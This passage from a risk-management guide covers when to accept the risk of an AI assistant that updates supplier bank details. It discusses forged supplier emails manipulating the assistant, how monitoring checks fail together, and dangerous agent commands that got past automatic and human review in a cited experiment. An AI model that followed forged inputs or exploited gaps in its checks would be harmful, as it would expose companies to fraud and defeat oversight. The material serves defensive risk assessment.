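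A threat's likelihood still matters when setting priorities. OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering the attacker's motive, access, resources and risk of being caught. A thief has a strong motive to change a bank account number and hardly any to change a fax number, so the company should focus on the account number first.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

It is tempting to add safeguards and multiply their failure rates. If two checks each miss 10% of bad writes, the product suggests that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation uses the second check's miss rate among the writes that the first check has already missed:

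share that passes both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Bad writes that pass both |
|---|---|
| 10% (the checks fail independently) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (they fail together) | 10% |

A pair of checks could even do better than 1% if each is strong where the other is weak. For supplier emails, however, the checks are likely to have the same weaknesses. If one model extracts an account number and another compares it with the same forged email, both will accept it. An employee who reads only that email will probably accept it too. Phoning the supplier on a number the company already had adds information that the thief doesn't control.

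Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, described in the previous section, gives some idea of how large the effect can be. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed, but they refused six. The commands that got past the automatic check were probably also the ones that looked most harmless to people.

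A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online shows how a group of errors can pass human review. A medicines company used an AI tool to propose risk ratings for manufacturing faults, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool's training data came from a factory that makes sterile products. Fault descriptions from a packaging site lacked the words the tool associated with danger, so it rated every fault there as medium or low. Each rating looked reasonable, and the reviewers noticed the problem only when they compared several months of results by site. A second reviewer reading one rating at a time would probably also have missed it.

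The earlier calculation of ordinary error also multiplied two rates, correctly, because the three quarters referred to errors that had already passed the first check. If employees corrected 75% of errors in general but only 40% of the subtler ones that reach them, the four errors that pass the first check each month would leave 2.4 lasting errors instead of one. A company should therefore measure a later check's success rate on the cases that reach it.

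### Are such figures false precision?

Someone could object that nobody knows the error rate to within a factor of two, so a sum such as £200,000 makes a guess look precise. Managers may remember the sum and forget the assumptions behind it. NIST gives this objection some support. It says there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, that people can oversimplify or game the measures, and that laboratory results may not match real use.

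The objection to single numbers is right, so the company should use ranges. Suppose the error rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, the first checks catch 60–90% of errors, and employees correct 50–80% of the rest in time. There would then be between 0.2 and 10 lasting errors a month. If the company could accept ten minor errors, it can go ahead without further measurement. If it could accept only two, it has to sample more writes or improve the checks first. Even this wide range shows whether more evidence would change the decision.

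The objection applies less to the worst case for manipulation, which depends mostly on settings people can test. An engineer can try to make a sixth account change and see whether the database rejects it. The weakest number is the time to detection, which the company can test by planting a harmless false change and timing how long it takes someone to report it.

Many organisations rate risks in words on a heat map, a grid that classifies them by severity and likelihood as low, medium or high. If two managers mean different things by "medium", the grid hides a disagreement that numbers would reveal. A company that runs the assistant has already accepted some level of loss, even if it refuses to estimate how much. When a figure really is unknown, the company should record it as unknown in the risk register. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or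 low.

An entry for the supplier assistant might look like this, with invented figures and a limit of one account change a day:

| | Ordinary error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Finance director | Finance director |
| Tolerance | Two lasting errors a month | A loss of £50,000 from one attack |
| Estimate | One a month, after sampling narrowed the range to 0.5–2 | At most £40,000, even if every call-back fails |
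| Basis | Random samples of writes and of later corrections | Tested database permissions, payment limits and detection time |
| Not known | Errors that nobody has ever noticed | How often attackers try, and how often calls go wrong |
| Decision | Accept | Accept with the call-back and the daily limit |

### When to decide again

An acceptance holds only for the system that the owner assessed. The draft PIC/S annex would require manufacturers to document every change to a model, the system around it or the process it serves, and to evaluate whether the model needs new tests. They would also have to justify any decision not to retest. In the supplier example, these events should reopen the decision:

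- **A new model or prompt.** Sampling has to start again.
- **A new tool or permission.** If the assistant can suddenly send email, an attacker could use it to write to suppliers in the company's name. The worst case then grows, even if the model has improved.
- **A new data source.** Connecting the assistant to a public web form lets more strangers put text in front of the model.
- **A new use.** After the errors at the packaging site, the medicines company began to require a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.
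- **Higher stakes.** If the company raises the payment limit from £20,000 to £50,000, the maximum loss rises from £40,000 to £100,000, which exceeds the director's tolerance.
- **Weaker review.** Fewer staff or a longer queue can delay detection and reduce the share of errors that people catch.
- **An incident or a near miss.** Four lasting errors in one month, or a forged request that reached the final call, may mean that an assumption was wrong.

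A provider may update a hosted model without telling its customers, and EMA asked its experts how manufacturers could keep track of changes in AI services that run in the cloud. A contract that requires notice of new versions would help. A fixed date for the next review would also help, because small changes can add up even when none of them seems important.

The owner also needs a way to withdraw acceptance. NIST says that if a system's risk is unacceptable, organisations should safely stop using it until they can manage that risk. For the supplier assistant, this requires someone with the authority to switch it off the same day and enough clerks who still know how to update the table by hand.
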